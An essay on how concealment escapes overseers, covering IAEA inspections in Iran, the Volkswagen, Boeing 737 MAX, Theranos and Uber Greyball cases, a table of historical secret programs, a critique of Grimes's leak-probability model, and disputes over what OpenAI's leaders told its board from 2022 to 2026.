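The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety at the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the board passed a resolution urging it to account for its uranium (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A second war began on 28 February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* mentions further hits on nuclear facilities in that war,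 while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) states that there were no more major strikes on them. Both may be correct if the later damage was limited.

Inspectors have been able to check only the Bushehr power station since February 2026, according to the Western statement in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Before the strikes, they had inspected sites in Iran almost daily. In September, the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

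The agency's report of 13 November 2026 gives the missing stock as 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran had enriched the 440.9 kilograms to as much as 60 per cent, in theory enough for about ten bombs if enriched further (CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*). Both quantities are the agency's estimates for June 2025, and it does not know how much survived the bombing or whether anybody has moved or enriched the uranium since.

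Inspectors call this a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Their measurements, seals and camera records formed an unbroken account of each container until they left. If they return and find 440 kilograms, they can measure it and compare it with their old figures. If they find 350, they will have to decide whether the bombs scattered the rest or somebody took it, which gets harder every month. They will have little evidence except the condition of the sites and what Iran chooses to provide.

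Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, wrote in the report that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Like the United Nations' inability to account for Iraq's weapons in 2002, this reflects missing evidence and does not show that Iran is making a bomb. Before June 2025, the agency had found no indication of a systematic weapons program. But unlike Iraq in 2002, Iran is known to have had the material shortly before inspectors lost track of it.

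Iran's government argues that the attacks caused the problem and that it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens more attacks. It accuses Washington and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action. Its deputy foreign minister said that a visit to the damaged sites would probably help the Americans judge how well their weapons had worked, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026). This worry has some basis because a precise account of the surviving uranium could serve as a list of targets. But the risk does not cancel Iran's obligations, and the agency maintains that no government can suspend a safeguards agreement.

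At the board meeting of 18 and 19 November, Iran, Russia and China made full inspections conditional on an end to attacks and threats. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By then, the United States had offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Grossi proposed restoring access in small technical steps without waiting for a peace agreement, but Iran had not accepted.

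## Companies that hid what their products could do, 2003 to 2020

Nuclear inspectors weigh and sample uranium themselves, but regulators of companies more often rely on the companies' own product tests, because they cannot test every car or aircraft design in full.

A company has no power to classify information. It relies mainly on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, and on non-disclosure agreements, in which employees and partners promise silence. Neither entitles it to withhold what a regulator can lawfully demand. A US law of 2016 also protects people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected offence, but an employee facing a large company's lawyers may not feel very safe. On the other hand, a company normally has to sell what it makes, so an outsider can buy or hire the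 product and try it. (AI developers can avoid this for a while by using a model only internally.)

Boeing and Uber hid what their software did, while the blood-testing company Theranos overstated what its machine could do. Volkswagen did both, hiding software in order to overstate how clean its cars were. Repeating a company's test under independent control will often expose an exaggeration, but it may not reveal a hidden function, however many times the test is run.

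### Volkswagen

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States. Its application must include results from a standard laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. It must also describe any device that changes how the emission controls work. The EPA refuses certificates to cars with a "defeat device", meaning one that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason.

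In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, were about to tighten. Volkswagen admitted in the statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that its supervisors realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough customers would want. Using an idea from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, their engineers instead wrote software that recognised the official test and ran the emission controls properly only during it.

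Some engineers objected that autumn. The head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. His successor approved the project again after a heated meeting in October 2007. In 2012 some cars developed faults, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used. Volkswagen then made the software better at recognising tests and installed the new version during maintenance, telling owners and regulators that it improved the cars.

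Outsiders found the problem by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesels could be clean, so it commissioned road tests of models sold under the stricter American limits. The request came in November 2012, according to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University engine laboratory that ran the tests. Team members Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000.

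In the spring of 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars over five routes in California with measuring equipment on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed within the limit except on a hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the permitted amount. The two worst cars had passed the standard test at a laboratory run by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, with emissions of roughly half the limit and a little over a third of it.

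The team had warmed the engines up before the road tests, so cold engines could not explain the difference. Some difference is normal, and Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, later said he would not be surprised by road emissions three or four times the laboratory level, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). Both cars' road emissions far exceeded that multiple of their own laboratory results on every route.

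The study showed only a discrepancy. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody, did not name the cars in their summary, and warned against generalising from three vehicles. They suggested that one car's filter-cleaning cycle might be interfering with its emission controls. The university publicly identified two of the three cars as Volkswagens only in September 2015, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

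Volkswagen employees had learned of the results in March 2014. In April a task force briefed a supervisor on the fines the company could face if regulators discovered the software. He and other supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. CARB, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In October Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and in December the company announced a voluntary recall. By the summer of 2015 the regulators were threatening to refuse to certify the 2016 models.

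On 18 August 2015 Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB that continued to conceal the software. The next day an employee ignored the script and told the regulator that some cars controlled their emissions differently in the laboratory. Volkswagen formally admitted using a defeat device on 3 September, more than nine years after work on the software began. The EPA made the matter public on 18 September. The Department of Justice counted about 585,000 affected cars in the United States, including some with larger Audi engines, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

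Volkswagen also lied about its larger diesel engine. In March 2015, its Audi division won approval for the engine by assuring the California Air Resources Board that it did not have the same emissions problem as the smaller one. When the EPA alleged on 2 November that the larger engine had the problem too, Volkswagen denied it. Audi admitted it to the EPA 17 days later.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017. The penalties came to $4.3 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees. The supervisors described in the plea all ranked below the management board, so the plea does not establish what the company's top leaders knew. American prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, and he denied wrongdoing.

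A later ICCT review suggests that the problem went beyond one company. It compared tests of European diesels built before 2017 with thresholds for likely cheating and found "suspicious" emission levels in 77 to 100 per cent of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT developed those thresholds itself, so the results justify investigating a model but do not prove that it contains illegal software.

### Boeing

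Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Airlines that already flew the previous 737 would save a lot of money if their pilots could switch to the MAX after a few hours of training on a tablet, known as Level B, instead of training in a full flight simulator. One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the training level, and a separate group decided whether the aircraft was safe to fly.

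The MAX's larger engines made its nose rise during an extreme high-speed turn used in certification tests. Boeing corrected this with MCAS, flight-control software that automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015 Boeing employees told the training evaluators that MCAS could operate only in that manoeuvre. Boeing later extended it to nearly the whole speed range, including the speeds used around takeoff and landing. Boeing admitted in its 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice that it told the FAA's safety group about the change but not the training evaluators. In August 2016 the evaluators provisionally approved Level B training based on the old description.

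That November one of Boeing's technical pilots noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The two men were responsible for giving the evaluators accurate information, and Boeing admitted that the pair deliberately withheld the change to protect the Level B decision. The first pilot twice asked the evaluators to delete MCAS from their report, saying it operated far outside normal flight. The report published in July 2017 didn't mention MCAS, so American airlines' manuals didn't either.

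The House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and concluded that the concealment involved more people and began earlier. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) from about 600,000 pages of records. They found that in June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

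In a 2012 simulation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Under federal guidance, pilots were expected to respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test. The staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, although no rule required Boeing to share the result. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they felt undue pressure.

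In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved giving MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but the technical pilot's surprise at the change eight months later suggests that he, at least, had not known about it.

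On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had the same trouble the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. The crew did not record this for the next crew. The training evaluators learned of MCAS's expanded operating range only after the crash, about two years after the two technical pilots had. One of those pilots then falsely told an evaluator that he had not known either. The MAX kept flying until March 2019, when MCAS contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people.

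The Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the training evaluators. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance program and paid $2.5 billion, much of it compensation to airlines. The agreement attributed the deception to the two technical pilots, while the House staff also blamed managers and the FAA. Prosecutors tried Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, for fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

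In 2024 the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a compliance program capable of preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge, according to a department filing, but a federal judge rejected the deal that December. Prosecutors then negotiated a settlement that required no guilty plea. In November 2025 the judge criticised the settlement but dismissed the case at their request, so Boeing was not convicted even though it had admitted the facts.

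### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19. She later claimed that its small machine could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. But the company used its own machines on patients for only about a dozen kinds of test and ran the rest on other manufacturers' analysers, some of which it had modified.

In 2010 Holmes sent the pharmacy chain Walgreens a favourable report on Theranos's technology with the logo of the drug company Pfizer on it. Pfizer had not approved the report, and Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the logo. A laboratory expert hired by Walgreens asked to compare the machine's results with a hospital's, but Theranos refused. Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly for fear of losing the business to a competitor, and began offering Theranos tests in its shops in 2013.

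The board was badly placed to notice. By 2014 it included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, but few people who knew much about laboratory medicine. Holmes also controlled enough votes to overrule it. John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, later wrote that an earlier board had decided to replace her in 2008 after executives complained that she was exaggerating, but that she talked the directors out of it.

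Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, knew the machine's limits, and so did many of the laboratory staff. Two recent graduates on the staff, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, had watched it fail quality checks. Shultz complained to Holmes and, under a false name, to New York State's laboratory regulator. He resigned in April 2014, at about the same time as Cheung. He also warned his grandfather, George Shultz, who believed Holmes.

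Both former employees helped Carreyrou despite their confidentiality agreements and threats from the company's lawyers. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived that month, and Carreyrou published his first article in October, two years after Walgreens customers began using the tests. An inspector had visited in 2013, but according to former employees, staff showed the inspector only the part of the laboratory with commercial analysers.

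The federal inspectors reported in January 2016 that some of the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate danger. In July the agency revoked the laboratory's licence. Carreyrou's reporting had started the public inquiry, but a newspaper could not force Theranos to open its records or close its laboratory. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani in 2022. Holmes's jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients.

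### Uber's Greyball

Uber often began operating its ride-hailing app in cities before the law allowed it. City inspectors tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. From 2014 Uber used a program called Greyball to identify suspected inspectors and give them a false version of the app, which showed cars that did not exist or no cars. It used the program in Portland, Oregon, and several other cities in the United States and abroad.

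Mike Isaac of the New York Times revealed the program in March 2017, using documents and accounts from four current and former employees. At least 50 people at Uber knew of it, and the company's lawyers had approved it. Uber argued that the program also protected drivers from people who meant to harm them. Within a week, it said it would stop using the program against local regulators. An inquiry by Portland's transport bureau found that in December 2014 Uber had blocked 17 accounts and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers, though the city learned the reason only from a newspaper more than two years later.

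### Which checks worked

Independent measurement did most to expose Volkswagen, but only under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. CARB's laboratory was also independent, but the cars passed there because it followed the published procedure. Uber similarly evaded Portland's inspectors because it could recognise them. Regulators therefore need to vary their tests and obtain products in ways that companies cannot anticipate.

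Theranos kept its machines in its own laboratories, which made them harder to evaluate, but anyone could still compare the results it sold with those of other laboratories. In the summer of 2015, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York had 60 healthy adults tested by Theranos and two established laboratories. Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two. The study was published in March 2016, too late to expose the company, but it showed that outsiders could have checked Theranos's results without seeing its machines.

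Insiders at all four companies knew the truth, but complaining to their managers achieved very little. Volkswagen's engineers objected in 2006 and again over later software changes, and both times their superiors overruled them. At Boeing, authorised representatives questioned in 2015 and 2016 whether MCAS could cope with a faulty sensor. The company did not properly address the problem, and the representative who raised it in 2016 did not tell the FAA. Disclosures worked when employees took them to someone outside who could act, as Cheung did. The Volkswagen employee who ignored his script spoke to a regulator that already had measurements and could block the next year's sales. Had the regulator lacked these, his superiors might simply have contradicted him.

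Reporters exposed Theranos and Uber because employees trusted them with information that the overseers did not have. No board is known to have uncovered any of these deceptions. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a shareholder suit over the Boeing directors' oversight to proceed, noting allegations that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The parties settled before trial, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true.

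At Boeing, no safeguard worked before the first crash, although the company had told the FAA's safety group about the expanded MCAS. If that group had routinely passed design changes to the FAA's training evaluators, Boeing's technical pilots could not have hidden the expansion from them. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems, including those that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The European Union introduced on-road emissions tests for new cars in 2017. Carder said that year that the United States still had no on-road emissions standard for cars.

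## How long large secrets last and what ends them

Volkswagen hid its emissions software from regulators for about nine years, and Uber hid Greyball for about three. The range is wider among government programs. A dash in the table below means that a number or date has no reliable source or does not apply.

| Secret | Began | People | Rival learned | Overseers learned | Public learned | What ended it |
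|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichswehr work in Russia | 1921 | – | Before 1926 | 1926 | December 1926 | Contractor, party informants, press |
| Lohmann's navy funds | 1923 | – | – | 1927 (the money) | 1927 (money), 1945 (purpose) | Money trail, former company director |
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 120,000 | By 1944 | 1944 (a few leaders), 1945 (Congress) | August 1945 | Announcement after Hiroshima |
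| True Soviet military budget | 1950s | 4 knew the total | By 1967 (estimates) | May 1989 | May 1989 | Gorbachev's announcement |
| U-2 | 1954 | – | 1956 | – | May 1960 | Soviet shootdown |
| Dimona | 1957 | – | 1960 (United States) | – | 1960 (reactor), 1986 (weapons) | Contractor's employee, later a technician |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1971 | Up to 65,000 | 1989 (its scale) | 1989 (Britain, United States) | 1992 (confirmed) | Defector |
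| South African bombs | By 1977 | – | 1977 (test site) | March 1993 | March 1993 | President's announcement |
| F-117 | 1978 | – | – | – | November 1988 | Pentagon announcement |
| Iraqi enrichment | About 1982 | – | 1991 | 1991 | 1991 | Lost war, defector, inspectors |
| Natanz | About 2000 | – | About 2001 | Mid-2002 | August 2002 | Imagery, purchases, exiles |
| Al Kibar | About 2001 | – | 2007 | April 2008 | April 2008 | Imagery, photographs from inside |
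| Volkswagen software | 2006 | – | – | September 2015 | September 2015 | Road tests, then an employee |
| Theranos tests | 2013 | – | – | 2015 | October 2015 | Two former employees, a reporter |
| Uber's Greyball | 2014 | At least 50 | – | March 2017 | March 2017 | Employees, a reporter |
| Boeing's expanded MCAS | 2016 | At least 2 | – | After October 2018 | After October 2018 | Crash |

In cases where records show both when a secret began and when overseers learned of it, the gap ranged from about two years to more than thirty, with a median of about five. The median is a poor guide to secrets in general, because the sample includes only secrets that came out and that historians or reporters then wrote about. The number of people involved made no obvious difference to how long a secret lasted. The Manhattan Project had 120,000 workers, and its purpose stayed hidden from the public for three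 years, while two Boeing pilots kept a secret from training evaluators for two years.

No rival government learned of a secret later than the public did. This is partly because rivals read newspapers, but American analysts learned about hidden Soviet military spending more than twenty years before Soviet citizens did.

### What each route reveals

People with inside knowledge helped to expose at least eight of the sixteen secrets, and spies at Los Alamos passed a ninth to the Soviet Union. Insiders are usually the best source on what a program is for. A satellite could photograph the institutes that Vladimir Pasechnik described, but it could not show that scientists there meant to make weapons. But insiders make mistakes about matters outside their own compartment, as Ken Alibek did, and their employers can prosecute or discredit them. Insiders also become less likely to expose secrets if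 AI systems take over work from employees who might have spoken.

Imagery and money trails tend to reveal that a secret program exists without showing what it is for. American analysts took two years to recognise the reactor at Al Kibar, and Kurd Wenkel traced Captain Lohmann's money to the navy but guessed the wrong purpose. Outside measurement has a similar limit. Road tests found high emissions from Volkswagen's cars, but the company took about another year and a half to admit the cause. Still, a measurement is harder to dismiss than a rumour because other people can repeat it.

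An accident gives outsiders a date and a place to investigate, but the people keeping the secret usually get to explain the accident first. The Soviet Union blamed the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk on infected meat, and that story lasted for over a decade.

Rival intelligence services often learn of a secret program early but say nothing, to protect a source, a negotiation or a planned attack, so their knowledge does little to help the program's own overseers. States and companies that disclose their own programs can give the fullest account, because they hold the records, but they also choose when to do it. F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's bombs after they had been dismantled, and Francis Pym told the Commons about Chevaline after spending on it had peaked.

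### Grimes's model

The best-known attempt to calculate how long a secret can last is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016, PLOS ONE). Grimes wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would involve too many people to stay secret.

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a small chance p of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that nobody does so in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treated this as the steady yearly rate of a Poisson process, a standard description of rare, independent events. The chance L that the secret is out after t years is then:

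L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. In 2013, Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an NSA program that collected internet communications. In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis after penicillin became available. In 1998, Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI, after sending his superiors hundreds of letters about it. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was, and calculated p from that.

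| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Yearly p per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Grimes took the lowest value, about four in a million, as the best case for the people keeping the secret. With 120,000 people, the size of the Manhattan Project's workforce, the yearly rate comes to about 0.38. Over three years that adds up to 1.14, so the chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−1.14), or about 68 per cent. For 60,000 people over 16 years, roughly the Soviet biological weapons program from the founding of Biopreparat to Pasechnik's defection, the chance is about 97 per cent. For 500 people over ten years, it is about 2 per cent. By Grimes's own calculation, a group can have at most 1,257 members if it wants to keep the risk below 5 per cent for ten years.

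The paper had a mathematical error, which readers found within three days. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as their members die, and for 5,000 people he found that the chance of exposure rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell. But L is the chance that the secret has come out by a given date, so it cannot fall. The reader nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared the result to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes had multiplied the whole period by the final year's low rate, when he should have added up the rates year by year. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product with an integral:

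L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ(1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

Here N(s) is the number of people at time s. For a group of constant size, the two formulas are the same, so the results for 120,000, 60,000 and 500 people do not change.

### Problems that the correction left

The yearly rate in the formula cannot exceed 1, however large N grows, so even a secret known to everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Because of this limit, Grimes's own estimate falls only from 3.68 years to 3.17 when the number of people rises from 411,000 to 714,000.

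The ceiling exists because the formula counts several leaks in one year as one, so its result depends on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) converts the same p to a weekly rate and finds that a secret shared by 886,640 drug company employees would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in 45 weeks. The yearly version gives about 160 weeks for the same people. Using the expected number of leaks, p times N, as the rate removes the problem. It raises the Manhattan Project's figure from 68 to about 76 per cent and barely changes the figures for small groups.

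Deciding whom to count is a larger difficulty. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the fullest critique of the model, Hagen (2022) objects that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its people know a secret. Grimes's figure of 30,000 for the NSA was its entire staff. He counted 500 people at the FBI, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Counting only those 28 would make p about 4.4 × 10⁻³, a thousand times his best-case value.

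Grimes deliberately overcounted people, because a large N gives a low p. That is fair as long as anyone using his p counts just as generously. The Soviet program shows how much the count affects the result. At Vector, only 30 of 4,200 employees had the clearance to know they were making weapons. If the same proportion held across the program, about 430 of its 60,000 people knew. Counting only those 430 lowers the formula's chance of exposure over 16 years from 97 per cent to 3 per cent. For the same 430 people, using the FBI value of p raises it to about 80 per cent.

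Counting only those who officially knew may also miss the people most likely to talk. The philosopher Dentith, whom Hagen cites, points out that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst had not taken part in the wrongdoing they exposed. They worked near it and found out about it. The number of such people depends on how well an organisation separates its compartments, and outsiders have no way to measure it.

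The model also assumes that people leak independently, but one person's decision affects another's. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung both helped the same reporter at Theranos, and each probably found it easier because the other did. A prosecution such as the Weltbühne trial can frighten many people at once. Political upheaval also affects everyone together, and Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed within months what had stayed hidden for nine years. A constant p understates the risk of exposure during upheaval and overstates it in calm periods.

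Finally, Grimes assumes that any leak exposes a secret, without specifying who has to hear or believe it, but his own cases contradict this. The researchers at Tuskegee published their results in medical journals and deceived only the patients about their treatment. Buxtun complained several times before anyone acted, and a group that included another Public Health Service employee, Bill Jenkins, wrote to two national newspapers without result. In 2006, seven years before Snowden's leak, the AT&T technician Mark Klein described the NSA's access to his company's network. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also spoke out. According to Hagen, Snowden succeeded where they had failed because he brought documents.

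By 1944 spies had told the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, while most members of Congress still knew nothing about it. The exposure that had been given a 68 per cent chance had therefore happened only if a leak to a foreign government counts as exposure.

Hagen is less convincing when he argues that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. He suggests that only a few hundred people might have needed to know that a moon landing was faked, but he offers this as an intuition and does not say how they would have deceived everyone else who worked on the flights. He also focuses mostly on whether the public comes to accept a claim, but a leak that newspapers ignore can still help an inspector or a committee with the power to demand files.

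The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, defended it by saying that three estimates of p were better than none. They are, but the highest is sixty times the lowest, so the model is more useful for comparing two ways of running the same program than for estimating the probability that either will leak. Halving the number of people who can find out roughly halves the risk from leaks when that risk is small, whatever the value of p.

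### The secrets missing from every list

Estimates of p based on exposed secrets are subject to survivorship bias because the sample leaves out secrets that are still being kept.

Suppose that 100 secret programs start in the same year and that 3 per cent of those still hidden become public each year. After twenty years, 46 are public and 54 are still hidden. A historian who studies the 46 will find that they stayed secret for about nine years on average, but the average for all 100, once every program has become public, is about 33 years. The historian's average is too low, even though the data on each of the 46 are correct, because it leaves out the programs that stay secret longest.

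The bias in Grimes's model comes from assuming that each of the three scandals had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. If each had only a 10 per cent chance, p would be about a seventh of his value. Grimes accepts that using exposed cases may make p too high, but thinks his generous head counts more than make up for it. The two errors do have opposite effects on p, but without a count of unexposed secrets there is no way to know which is larger.

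Programs that governments chose to reveal offer a partial check, because they did not enter the sample through a leak. The F-117 stayed officially secret for almost ten years despite its crashes, and the National Reconnaissance Office for 31 years despite newspaper reports. These cases suggest that a well-run program can stay officially secret for decades despite partial leaks.

Argentina provides a clearer test, since it built a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in secret and then announced it. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of declassified American, British and West German assessments, finds no mention of the plant in any of them before the announcement. Yet a 1985 CIA paper claimed that the agency had known of it since 1981. The study suggests that American intelligence may have found the building without learning its purpose, which would reconcile the two accounts.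 A former Argentine official recalled that the American embassy's nuclear attaché had asked to inspect the site because of satellite pictures, and that his hosts took him on a camouflaged tour.

Declassified programs are also a biased sample. Governments are more likely to reveal work that succeeded or no longer matters. The programs' durations are also minimums, because a secret the government announced might otherwise have lasted longer before leaking. In principle, a cleared auditor could use the Pentagon's own records to calculate what share of the special access programs started in a given decade had leaked, and publish it without naming any of them, but no such figure has appeared.

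### Counts of secret nuclear programs

Nuclear weapons development is the one field where scholars have tried to list every known attempt. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, sorts the attempts by method. Some states hedge by developing the technology without committing to a bomb. Others sprint openly, pursue a weapon while protected by a stronger power, or hide the work until it is finished.

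Narang found that of ten states that tried to hide a nuclear weapons program, only South Africa got a bomb, according to a 2024 NDU Press review of his later book. He credits South Africa's success partly to its skill in disguising what its enrichment plant could do. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he warns that the discovery of a hidden program is itself likely to cause a crisis.

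Nine of the ten programs failed, but not necessarily because they were caught. A state can also abandon a bomb because it runs out of money, loses a war or changes government. The list includes only programs that somebody eventually learned about, so it would miss a country that tried in secret, gave up and destroyed the records.

A civilian cover may also make a secret program harder to hide. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a nuclear energy program increases the chance that outsiders detect a parallel weapons program, because it attracts attention and pressure. Biopreparat's civilian work, by contrast, allayed suspicion for years. One likely reason is that vaccine factories, unlike nuclear power stations, had no inspectors.

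Other studies measure how well intelligence agencies judged foreign programs, and they appear to disagree. *Misunderestimation* (2006), apparently an early version of a 2014 article by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examined sixteen of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated their progress much more often than it had underestimated or correctly judged it, mainly for policy-related reasons. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80 per cent of those it could test were correct. The early assessments were very inaccurate, and analysts improved by learning from their mistakes. The study of India and Argentina found that clear overestimates were a minority.

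Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things. The 2021 study covers ten years and measures whether analysts correctly judged a country's intentions. The 2006 paper covers progress in countries already thought to have tried, so it leaves out correct judgments that a country was not trying. Neither directly measures how often an agency missed a hidden plant, the error that matters most for secrecy. An agency can both overestimate and underestimate the same country. In the 1970s American analysts exaggerated Argentina's interest in nuclear explosives, and within a few years they had missed, or failed to understand, its enrichment plant.

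Even a program that nobody hides can surprise the people watching it. India did not conceal its nuclear facilities, yet American and British analysts failed to predict its 1974 test, partly because they assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American agencies in the 1940s thought 1953 was the most likely date, and General Groves predicted that it would take twenty years.

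West Germany had a much weaker intelligence service but judged Indian and Argentine capabilities well, probably because its companies and scientists worked with both countries' nuclear industries and could see orders, drawings and staff that satellites could not.

A newer work, *Replication Data for: The Disclosure Dilemma*, describes a dataset of intelligence disclosures to the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared with all known proliferation cases. It reports that governments shared more once the agency got better at protecting the information. If so, part of the delay between a rival state discovering a secret program and an overseer learning of it comes from the rival's fear of losing sources, and better protection can shorten that delay. Better protection would not have helped at Al Kibar, where Israel kept quiet because it was planning an attack.

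## What AI companies told boards, regulators and the public, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Helen Toner, a director at the time, nobody told the board beforehand. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's directors had an unusually strong claim to be told, because they ran the nonprofit that controlled the business and owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors.

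Toner accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of withholding information for years and sometimes lying to the board. According to PYMNTS, she also said that he had not disclosed his involvement with the company's startup fund and had several times given the directors inaccurate information about its formal safety processes. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within a week after employees threatened to quit. Toner and other directors left.

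BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He added that an independent review had found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. His reply addressed the directors' motives but not whether anyone had told them about ChatGPT. The omission may have been innocent, since OpenAI launched the chatbot quietly and its managers may not have expected much of it. The complaint about safety processes is more serious, because directors could see for themselves that the chatbot was online but relied on managers to tell them how it had been checked.

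In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also said that much of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. His testimony confirms that the directors knew of the accusation in 2023, but it is weaker evidence that the accusation was true.

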